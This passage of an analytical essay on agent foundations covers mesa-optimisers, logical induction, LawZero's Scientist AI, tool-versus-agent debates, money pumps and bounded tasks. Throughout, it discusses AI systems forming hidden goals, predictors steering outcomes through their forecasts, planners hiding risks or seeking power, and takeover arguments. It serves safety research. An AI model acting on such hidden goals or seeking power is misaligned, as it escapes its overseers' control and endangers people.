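*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) treats this last problem much more fully. Developers create a neural network by running a training algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers until it scores well on some objective. The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches among possible networks. The network it finds usually isn't an optimiser, but it could be one if, for instance, it compared several plans and picked the one it predicted would turn out best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and the training algorithm the base optimiser.

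A system is an optimiser in their sense only if it runs a search internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Two systems could therefore behave identically although only one is an optimiser, and a measure of behaviour such as MEG could not distinguish them.

The inner search has its own criterion for success, which the developers did not choose. Suppose developers train a program to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A program that looks for doors and a program that looks for red things will both get perfect scores. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the first program will still go to a door, while the second will navigate just as competently to a red chair.

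Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show why training might favour inner search. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of options. The base optimiser has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's fixed habits, or it can spend f(x) of them on giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself each time it faces a problem. If there are N kinds of situation and each needs completely different habits, the tuning has to stretch over all of them, whereas the inner search can go entirely into the situation at hand. The total for each situation is

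(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training picks the x that makes this largest.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that P is 1,000 and that creating x bits of inner search takes x² bits. With 2 kinds of situation, habits alone give 500 bits for each, and the best amount of inner search raises this to only 500.5. With 60 kinds, habits alone give about 17 bits for each, while the best mixture, which has 30 bits of inner search, gives about 32 in total, nearly twice as much. So the more varied the work, the greater the benefit of producing a network that searches.

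A training process that prefers short programs might also produce a general maze-solver, even if it only ever sees one maze, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter than the directions through one very long maze. Hubinger and colleagues add that memory makes inner search easier to learn, and that a system which has to predict people may learn to optimise by modelling them, since people optimise.

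They suggest one remedy that fits well with Bensinger's advice: training many separate systems on narrow tasks. But the argument also means a developer can't avoid agents just by deciding not to build one. Someone who only wants a good question-answerer may get a system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. To recognise or prevent this, the developer needs to know what an optimiser is and when training produces one.

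Much of this was speculation in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues called their model a toy, said that the AI of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and gave no example from an ordinary network. Still, the conditions they listed fit today's language models rather well. Developers train these models on human-written text and an enormous variety of tasks, and many of the models write out long intermediate reasoning, which works as a kind of memory. It is harder to say whether the models contain a search in the required sense. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that "optimizer" has no precise general definition and that researchers can see only a little of what happens inside a network.

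### Sensible beliefs about unproved mathematics

Logical induction is a successful example of this kind of theory. It is an answer to part of Emmy's world-model problem, namely how an agent can reason when it hasn't had time to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Every statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit should think there is about a 10% chance that it's a 7.

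In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. A reasoner that assigns a statement 75% probability must buy and sell that share at 75 cents. A slow, reliable process publishes newly proved theorems every day, like mathematicians submitting checked proofs to a database.

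The reasoner's opponents are traders. A trader is any strategy that uses the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell, as long as a computer can work out each day's orders reasonably fast (technically, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days). A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible winnings are not. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears in the database, each new share earns a sure 50 cents, and the trader has risked only what it spent before that day.

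A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit it. The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this criterion, whatever process publishes the proofs.

The construction has to deal with statements like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy. If it is 60 cents, the statement is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring each trader's buying and selling to change smoothly with prices. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between, and every trader has some prices at which it doesn't trade. The program combines more and more traders into one as the days go by, and sets its prices so that this combined trader doesn't trade.

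Imagine a computer program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. It slows drastically as its input grows, so checking the first output takes a day, the second ten days and the third a hundred. Let statement n be "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2", which is quick to write down however long it takes to check. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner that meets the criterion will believe statement n by day n, with a confidence that approaches 100% as n grows, even if the proof is still far in the future.

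The proof works by imagining a trader who would profit if this were false. The trader waits for a day when that day's statement costs less than 95 cents, buys one share, holds it until the proof arrives, and collects a dollar. Then it starts again. It never has more than a dollar at stake, and it makes at least 5 cents each time. If the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often, the trader's winnings would have no limit, which the criterion forbids. From some day onwards, then, the price must stay at 95 cents or above. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar. (The full proof uses a smoother version of this trader.)

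Similar arguments show that the reasoner assigns a probability of about 10% to "this digit is a 7" for distant digits of pi, if there is no quick way to predict them. It also learns what it currently believes and comes to expect its future beliefs to be better, which bears on the delegation problem. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted in such a reasoner. They designed their reasoner to have two of these, and ten more followed. This is decent evidence that the criterion captures something real about good reasoning.

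Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The theorem guarantees that the reasoner will eventually succeed, but gives no useful bound on when. Their work is still an excellent example of what Bensinger had in mind, because the theorem is about one component of agency, reasoning. The reasoner has no goals, takes no actions, and doesn't even choose what to think about.

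### Whether theory has to come first

Many people around MIRI go further than saying such theory would be useful, and argue that safe AI depends on it. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Developers make powerful AI by searching for programs that work, and they don't understand the programs they find.
2. Tests can't show that a program nobody understands will go on behaving well.
3. Developers should therefore choose a kind of system that they can understand from the start.
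4. Such systems are rare among all those that would work, so nobody is likely to hit on one by luck.
5. To find one, researchers need concepts that they don't have, and they won't pick them up just by making AI more capable.

For the second step, Demski and Garrabrant offer a simplified case. Someone wants a program that prints 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. They can run the program but can't read it. Among programs of a given length, some will print 1 for an immensely long time and then print 0. As programs get longer, the longest such wait grows faster than any formula a computer could calculate, so in the worst case no feasible test is long enough. The case is extreme, though, and the job would be much easier for someone who could read the program. Some researchers are trying to decipher neural networks in this way, and if they succeed, the second step becomes much weaker.

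A commenter on *We are confused about agency* supports the third step by pointing out that people can write programs they know how to verify, even though they can't verify every program. The fourth step has the least support, since nobody knows how to count the possible designs. The fifth is a judgement about how research goes. Demski and Garrabrant share it, but they admit that evolution produced human brains by brute force, without understanding. They don't try to defend the whole argument. They present embedded agency mainly as an intellectual puzzle, because they think curiosity helps researchers notice bad assumptions, but they still aim to learn enough to make the alignment problem more manageable.

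Dewey, who had proposed the fix for the reward button, came to doubt the approach. By 2017 he worked on grants for technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and he explained his doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). One was that if the research were very promising, he would have expected it to win over more AI researchers, but few were convinced even among those who thought carefully about the risks. He also saw more hope in AI that learns from people how to reason, an approach associated with the researcher Paul Christiano.

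Few researchers took up this work, but it was so far from ordinary machine learning that their small number is only modest evidence against it. The comparison with Christiano's approach is more serious. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a version of that approach in which many copies of a modest reasoner split a hard problem into pieces and solve them together. They object that the reasoner has to know how to split problems *safely*. With so much computing power available, it could easily fall back on a brute-force search, which would bring back the problems of Goodhart's law and stray optimisers. If they are right, Christiano's approach needs some of the same theory.

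A deeper disagreement is about whether a neat theory of agency exists. Ngo's *Realism about rationality* (2018) described the assumption that one does, and asked whether rationality is more like momentum, which physicists can define exactly, or like fitness in biology, which is useful but too messy for exact laws. The dispute continued in the comments on *We are confused about agency*. One side accepts that expected-utility theory works for ideal agents but sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of limited ones. The other replies that when a theory has this many flaws, a better one usually exists, and that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The second point only describes what a neat theory would look like if there were one.

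Logical induction is a fairly neat theory of a limited reasoner, so such theories are possible, although the reasoner is "limited" only in a very loose sense. Even if a messy theory could never certify that a system is safe, it might be enough to help developers anticipate likely failures, as the theory of evolution helps doctors anticipate drug resistance.

Critics also object that ideal agents have little to do with neural networks. Demski and Garrabrant compare this objection to a programmer complaining that a theorist's model is too slow to run, when the theorist only meant it to help understand something that faster programs also do. They worry that the developers of a future AI will think with the wrong concepts, and don't claim that the AI will fail because it is bad at, say, the five-and-ten problem. This is a fair answer, but it makes the research very hard to assess, since no particular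 failure of a real system would show that the theory had been needed.

Finally, theory might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, because people who understand good reasoning can also build better reasoners. This worry led MIRI to announce in 2018 that it would keep most of its new results private by default. The danger from published work looks small so far. A participant in the same discussion observes that self-improving systems designed from theory tend to be impractical compared with cruder machine learning. Supporters can't take much comfort from this, because theory that is too remote from practice to make AI more capable may also be too remote to make it safer.

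### How the work has fared

MIRI kept most of its failed 2017 project private, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the idea was bad or the researchers ran out of time. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This is awkward for the argument that theory must come first, because the organisation that did most to promote it still thought the theory was necessary but no longer expected it to be developed soon enough.

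Others have continued to study agency. Hutter has returned to AIXI's failures as a model of an embedded agent, one that is part of its own world. Researchers had often asserted these failures, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to state them exactly and prove that they occur. They concentrate on a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the history it has to predict. *We are confused about agency* mentions Abram Demski's interest in "understanding trust" and names Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel as two researchers who work directly on the general problem of agency. Most of the others, according to the essay, work on one confusion that seems relevant to safety.

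In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Alex Altair says he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need for an experiment. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it, but Altair thinks people studying AI already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what will follow from them. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks they would be too dangerous to build just for an experiment. His model for this work is Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

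A commenter on Altair's essay, who describes himself as an outsider to AI safety, disagrees with almost all of this. He argues that researchers can already study two kinds of partial agent, humans and current AI models, and that the models are easy to test. He sees no reason to trust a theory of agency about the first powerful AI if it can't explain anything about humans or current models. He also thinks Turing is a misleading example, because people remember the few pieces of pure theory that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that didn't, and because computation may be unusual in having such a tidy definition. Another reader answers that most experiments don't produce useful results either, and that many of science's basic concepts came from thought experiments. The commenter replies that those concepts earned acceptance only after people had tested them.

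The commenter's argument is stronger than Altair's, at least now that capable AI agents are in daily use. Altair could still be right that he can't learn what he wants to know from today's models. But if a theory explained when people and today's models behave like ideal agents and when they don't, its claims about more powerful systems would be easier to believe. Testing a theory this way doesn't require anyone to build something dangerous.

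*We are confused about agency*, written by someone closely involved in the research, criticizes the field's own slogan, which is also its title. It finds "we" unclear, since the phrase could mean that nobody understands agency, that humanity as a whole doesn't although some specialists do, or only that the speaker doesn't. The first calls for research and the second for education. The author also puts about 65% probability on "confused" being the wrong word. On this view, agency is like life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and a huge variety of mechanisms. Someone can be ignorant of many of the mechanisms without lacking the basic concepts. A critic in the comments thinks the comparison supports the opposite view, since biologists before Darwin also knew a great many facts but lacked the most important idea.

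The author would prefer that people name the specific things that confuse them, such as what it means for one system to reliably allow another to correct it. A theory of this would be more immediately useful to someone building limited systems than a complete theory of agency, and it may be easier to develop. As the author remarks in the discussion, AI safety mostly requires people to be less confused about the specific agent they are going to build.

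## Whether a capable system can lack parts of agency

Anyone who wants to build a limited system needs to know which parts of agency they can leave out while keeping the system able to do hard work. Several people have proposed designs that leave out some parts, and others have argued that any omitted part will come back. The most developed design is the Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio as its scientific director, is now trying to build it.

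### An AI that only predicts

Bengio wants a system that is as intelligent as possible but has no goals of its own and few ways to act. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares such a system to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple down the same way whoever is under the tree, and someone who knows the law can work out where the apple will land without preferring one spot to another. The designers keep intelligence because it is the part people want to use.

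In the 2025 design, a world model generated theories about what causes what, and an inference machine used them to calculate the probability of an answer. LawZero has since rearranged and renamed these components. The Predictor now returns the probabilities, and the Explainer generates theories for the Predictor to evaluate.

People write for many purposes, so a model that learns to imitate their text also learns to imitate those purposes. LawZero plans to rewrite most of the training text as facts about who said what. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote that it does. Only direct measurements, proofs and program outputs would go in as plain facts. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would start to repeat them, whereas the Scientist AI should only get better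 at understanding the people who make them.

The Predictor then learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a probability of 0.05. An ordinary language model also calculates probabilities, but for which words come next. When a text in the data contains a claim, the Predictor must include the claim's truth among the possible reasons somebody made it. This trains it to judge truth in subjects where almost all the data is hearsay.

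On harder questions, the Explainer generates relevant statements, such as the steps of a possible proof, and the Predictor averages over them. Suppose one theory has 90% of the weight and implies a 1% chance that a drug causes serious harm, while its rival has 10% of the weight and implies a 40% chance. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would answer 1%. The Explainer can generate inventive and even misleading statements, as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally.

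Finally, a surrounding program decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm is if the user gets the answer, and how likely the harm is otherwise. It then compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

excess risk = log [ p₁ / (1 − p₁) ] − log [ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ]

where p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer and p₀ the probability without it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance that they will at 55%, and the chance that telling the user leads to harm at 30%. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the excess risk would be about 3.7. The program withholds the answer when this number reaches a threshold that the designers have chosen.

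The surrounding program, which people can read and audit, also handles any actions the system needs, such as searching a database. The complete system may therefore be somewhat agentic, but its designers would know where the agency is.

### How goals could get back in

A user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent without changing it. Bengio and colleagues describe someone who asks it how to achieve a goal, follows the answer, reports what happened and asks again. They would deal with this through guardrails, security and regulation. Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version might be safe if users could not ask about the behaviour of agents, for instance what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. That would be a serious restriction, because many useful questions are about what people will do.

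Goals could also develop inside the Predictor, because predictions can influence what they are about. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example, in which a number starts at zero and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The Predictor's forecast affects the chance of a rise, and any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true. If the Predictor announces a 60% chance, the chance becomes 60%.

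Every forecast in this range is perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives the Predictor no reason to choose one over another. It could announce a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number was below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was above. It would then steer the number towards 10 without making an inaccurate forecast.

LawZero's remedy is a rule called "consequence invariance", under which training must never reward or select a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Mathematically, if nothing in the past distinguishes two possible futures, swapping them must not change the training. In the example, rises and falls are mirror images, so a Predictor that respects this symmetry and favours a rise when the number is at 5 must equally favour a fall at −5. It therefore can't steer towards 10 from everywhere, but it could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio, Richardson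 and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a training process obeys the rule.

The rule allows the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. This matters because critics have found the original idea puzzling. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, for example, lists among Bengio's philosophically difficult claims that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. In the 2026 version, the Predictor treats its released answers as events in the world and can work out what they lead to. LawZero therefore keeps at least some self-modelling but leaves out any preference about the results.

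### What the safety proof covers

Even a training process that never rewards goals might produce a Predictor with a hidden goal by accident, as Hubinger and colleagues feared for learned optimisers in general. The central theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability of this:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if it would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit, even with the guardrail in place. To define R, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands by how badly they do on the training objective. In each band, some fraction of randomly initialised Predictors would be dangerous, and R is the largest of these fractions. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most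 one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because it relies mostly on the assumption that R and C are small. The paper supports this assumption with an example in which a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and a harm happens only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

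But a neural network's mistakes are rarely independent. If a Predictor wrongly treated dependence on a chatbot as impossible, for example, that one error might lead it to approve all 10,000 messages. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the calculation only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, though, nobody knows how small R is. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

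*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, describes the chance of ending up with a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. This is accurate when read with those conditions, but the paper does not estimate the chance for any real system. The theorem also excludes several kinds of harm, including misuse, honest mistakes due to a lack of data, and harm from agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor.

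A simpler argument applies in the long run. The training objective has a single best solution, which is the probabilities an ideal reasoner would calculate from the data, so more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to it. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with agents, which they expect to become more dangerous with more computing power. I think this contrast is the best reason to pursue the design.

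Even an ideal reasoner can miss a danger if its data contains no sign of it, so extra computing power would not help with every kind of error.

LawZero has published much more theory than measurement. The step that rewrites the training text has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave empirical tests of their main assumptions to future work. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

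The one experiment among the papers that LawZero lists is about existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by blanking out some of it or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use this kind of blanking in training, so a model might in principle be able to notice that it is being trained. The result is a warning about how much a network may register about itself without being designed to, but it isn't a test of the Scientist AI. There is no published evidence yet that such a system would be highly capable.

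### Separate services, and a combination to avoid

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in 2019 to leave out unity instead of goals. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing one kind of job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones. The collection could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including improve itself, although no single part would have long-term goals or a view of the whole.

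In Ngo's terms, Drexler's collection lacks coherence and each service lacks scale. Such a collection could plausibly have general ability, since companies already do things that no employee could do or fully understand. But companies also pursue goals that no employee chose, and a collection of services might do the same. AI development has also taken a different course from the one Drexler described. Developers found that a single large model trained on a broad range of data did better at most jobs than a specialised system for each, so the services people use today are often one general model with different instructions.

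Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2025 that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent but narrow and passive, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would allow systems like these and use limits on computing power and strict legal liability to keep developers from combining all three properties.

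None of the lists above includes generality as a component of agency, so Aguirre's proposal offers another way to limit a system. Bengio and colleagues also mention narrow knowledge as a way to make an agent safer, along with a smaller range of actions and a shorter planning horizon. But all three of Aguirre's properties come in degrees, and the coding agents of 2026 already have a fair amount of each. His proposal would now require developers to halt or reverse work they have already begun.

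### Why tools might lose to agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI that recommends actions without taking them. He criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for overlooking the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries it out, while the tool shows the user its answer, the likely consequences and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps. Karnofsky thought that people could develop very powerful AI as a tool and check its advice before acting on it.

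The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, for two reasons. Agents are more useful, because a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive. In high-speed trading, for instance, the opportunity is gone before anyone can read the recommendation. Agents are also better at learning, because they can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time.

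A textbook example shows how large the advantage in learning can be. Suppose a machine fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a learner wants to find the limit to within one degree. If it only receives results from tests at random temperatures, it will need about 1,000. If it can choose the temperature of each test, it can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on. Each test halves the range, so ten are enough.

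The Scientist AI gives up some of this advantage. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all the past data equally well, it averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. Its designers reply that people or the surrounding program can choose the tests. The program could use the Predictor to forecast the result of each possible test and then choose the most informative one, and in the temperature example it would also need only ten tests. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would even allow a learned component to decide which databases or programs to consult, provided that its success is measured only by the accuracy of the answer and never by its effects on the world.

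This answers Gwern's point about learning fairly well where the choice is easy to describe. It is less convincing for research that requires thousands of small decisions an hour. Either people write a program to make those decisions, which is hard, or developers train a system to make them, which looks a lot like training an agent. An objective of accuracy alone would also need careful limits, since a system might take over more computers to get more accurate answers.

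Gwern's point about usefulness is harder to answer, but it implies that somebody will probably build agents, not that a tool will turn into one. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and they think only global coordination can prevent this. They hope countries will find it easier to agree if a safer system offers many of the same benefits. Gwern's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that limited systems will stay in the lead, but it has little bearing on whether they are possible.

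### Plans strong enough to be dangerous

Yudkowsky's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even without competition. In a written debate in 2021, Ngo suggested to him that an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be much less agentic. Ngo's example was an AI that proves theorems far beyond human ability but has no goals about the real world.

Yudkowsky replied that hard problems tend to have the same structure. A problem-solver has to search through options, predict what each one leads to and find one with a result that scores highly. An AI that can do this well for one kind of result has most of what it needs to do it for others. He compared the idea of a capable but harmless problem-solver to a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. Training on red cars would produce the ability to drive blue ones whether anyone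 wanted it or not. The view that this sort of planning is part of all powerful thought is sometimes called "pervasive consequentialism".

He made an exception for some problems just beyond human reach. An AI might prove a theorem like this by combining a huge number of shallow patterns with a lot of search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But he doubted that such an AI could do anything as difficult as solving alignment.

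Ngo replied that an AI trained mainly on science might become better than people at science well before it becomes better than them at seizing power. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete with each other, and hardly at all to do science, yet they can do it. In a later discussion, Ngo pointed out that humans took over the planet without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. An AI could prove it before becoming able to take over.

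Ngo's opponents in that discussion answered that general problem-solvers take indirect routes. A person who had to win at chess by any means would buy a chess program rather than study the game, and for a harder task would start by acquiring money and influence. A chess engine doesn't do this, because its programmers could describe every possible move and so confine its search to the board. Nobody can describe every possible move for a task like building a successful company in a crowded industry, which also involves outwitting other people. Ngo accepted most of this but thought it didn't address his question. He argued that a highly agentic AI will misbehave on almost any task, so its misbehavior on a particular task doesn't show that the *first* AI able to do that task must be highly agentic.

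Ngo is right about the logic, but neither side had a way to measure how agentic an AI must be to do a given task. Later language models are far better at mathematics and programming than those of 2021, which fits Ngo's view that such abilities can come before any attempt to take over. But developers have also trained the strongest models to act as agents, so their success is weak evidence of what a system without goals could achieve.

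It helps to separate finding a plan from wanting someone to carry it out. A planner could score its options by either of two questions:

- How well would the goal be met if people carried out this plan?
- How well would the goal be met if the planner output this text?

The questions sound alike but give a planner very different incentives. A planner that uses the second question has a reason to hide a plan's risks, or to write something that persuades people to give it more power, if this makes success more likely. A planner that uses the first question gains nothing from a misleading description and has no reason to care whether people throw the plan away.

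A plan that scores well on the first question can still be a disaster for anyone who carries it out. In 2023 Bensinger himself argued that the danger is in the plans. A plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some extremely difficult feat of engineering would probably involve gathering resources and overcoming obstacles in ways that are deadly to people, even if no agent had produced it. People could reject a plan they understood to be harmful, but a plan may be useful because it contains ideas they would not have had.

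So a planner with no desire to see its plan carried out won't work against people, but its plan may still be unsafe. Someone still has to check the plan, and a neutral Predictor would help by estimating the harm from each step. Training can also blur the distinction. If developers reward a planner whenever people accept its plans and the plans succeed, they teach it to use the second question. LawZero's ban on rewarding consequences is meant to prevent this, and it applies to planners as much as to predictors.

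### World models in general agents

Researchers have proved that one component of agency comes with general ability. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues show that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one place and then another. For every goal of up to a certain number of steps, the agent's chance of success must be close to the best possible.

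The proof shows how an outsider could recover the probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with a probability of 0.7, which the outsider doesn't know. The outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals for 10 presses: the door opens at least 7 times, or it opens fewer than 7 times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has picked. The chance of at least 7 is about 65%, so a competent agent picks that goal. If the outsider raises the dividing line to 8, the chance of reaching it falls to about 38%, and the agent switches to the other goal. From this switch, the outsider can infer that the probability is near 0.7. More presses give a more exact estimate, with an error roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number.

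The method fails for agents that can handle only single-step goals, because such an agent may do well without any information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random.

The theorem makes it harder to leave out some components while keeping others. A designer might want an agent that can achieve almost any long-term goal but knows nothing about certain things, such as its own off switch. But if some of the goals it can achieve involve the switch, it must have learned how the switch works. The designer would also have to restrict the range of goals the agent can achieve. Richens and colleagues also see a safety benefit, since researchers may be able to extract an agent's world model and inspect it.

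But the theorem only proves that systems that pursue goals have world models. It doesn't prove that every world model pursues goals, so it doesn't rule out the Scientist AI, which would be a world model with no goals.

### Money pumps

The remaining argument is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose out to those with consistent ones, so capable systems will tend to become expected-utility maximisers. The usual illustration is a "money pump". Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo and Oslo to Rome, and will pay $5 to swap a ticket for one she likes better. She starts with a ticket to Oslo and swaps it for Paris, then Rome, then Oslo again, paying $5 each time. She now has the ticket she started with and $15 less, and she loses another $15 every time she repeats the cycle.

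John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences are not circular and meet a few other conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Many people concluded that a sufficiently capable AI would look like a maximiser, because it would have noticed and removed any preferences that made it lose money for nothing.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in 2018 that consistency doesn't imply goals in any worrying sense. He imagined a robot that does nothing but twitch. If the history of the world in which the robot twitches exactly as it does scores 1, and every other history scores 0, then the robot perfectly maximises expected utility. Nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, because it never trades. To conclude that a consistent AI will gather resources, one must also assume that its preferences are about how the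 world turns out rather than about its own behaviour. That may well be true of the AI systems people build, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley went further. He argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid being exploited, because the theorems people cite assume part of what they are supposed to prove, including that an agent can rank any two options. Suppose someone has no preference between a violin and a camera, even if the violin comes with an extra $10. (If she were exactly indifferent between the two, the $10 would make her prefer the violin.) She starts with the violin and $10 and agrees to swap them for the camera. If she then agrees to swap the camera for the violin alone, she has lost $10.

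Thornley's solution is for an agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading the violin and $10 for the camera, she refuses to trade the camera for the violin alone. She doesn't prefer anything she gave up to the camera, and she still doesn't rank violins against cameras. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent with such gaps in its preferences can often do better by committing in advance to a way of filling them, so the gaps may not last. Even if they are right, their claim is about what some agents have reason to do, and further argument would be needed to show that training pushes real systems in that direction.

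The original argument is partly right. If a trading program kept losing money on trades that brought it back to where it started, its developers would notice the losses and fix it. But this pressure exists only where someone offers such trades and the losses count in training. It can make a program consistent about trading without giving it preferences about anything else, just as a chess engine is consistent about chess.

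Consistent beliefs don't require preferences about outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, and is willing to bet accordingly, someone can sell it both bets for $1.20 in total and pay out only $1. LawZero's training objective penalises such contradictions, so it also pushes the Predictor's two probabilities towards a sum of 100%. This gives the Predictor no reason to prefer either outcome.

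## What counts as a bounded task

LawZero hopes that the Scientist AI will be safe because it has no goals. Proponents of task-directed AI hope that it will be safe because its goals are small, but defining a small goal is surprisingly hard.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal or subgoal that an AI can meet as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, because it covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time, and more effort always leads to a result the system prefers.

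"Fill this cauldron" looks like a bounded task, since there is only one cauldron and it can only get so full. But whether an AI ever finishes also depends on how it chooses between plans.

### The broom that keeps pouring

In Disney's film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron for him, and the broom goes on fetching water until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky used the scene in a talk at Stanford, which appears in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Arbital's version adds a deadline of 1 pm and gives the broom this score:

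U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise

The goal is bounded in space and time, and the broom can't score more than 1. If the broom is an expected-utility maximiser, its expected utility is 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full), which is the probability that the cauldron is full. The broom therefore picks whatever makes a full cauldron most probable.

After a few buckets the cauldron looks full, but the broom can't be completely certain. Its cameras might be faulty, or its memory corrupted. The cauldron might also have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, as Soares suggested in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). Suppose these possibilities leave a doubt of 0.001, and each extra bucket halves it:

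| Extra bucket | Doubt afterwards | Gain in expected utility | Gain minus a cost of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
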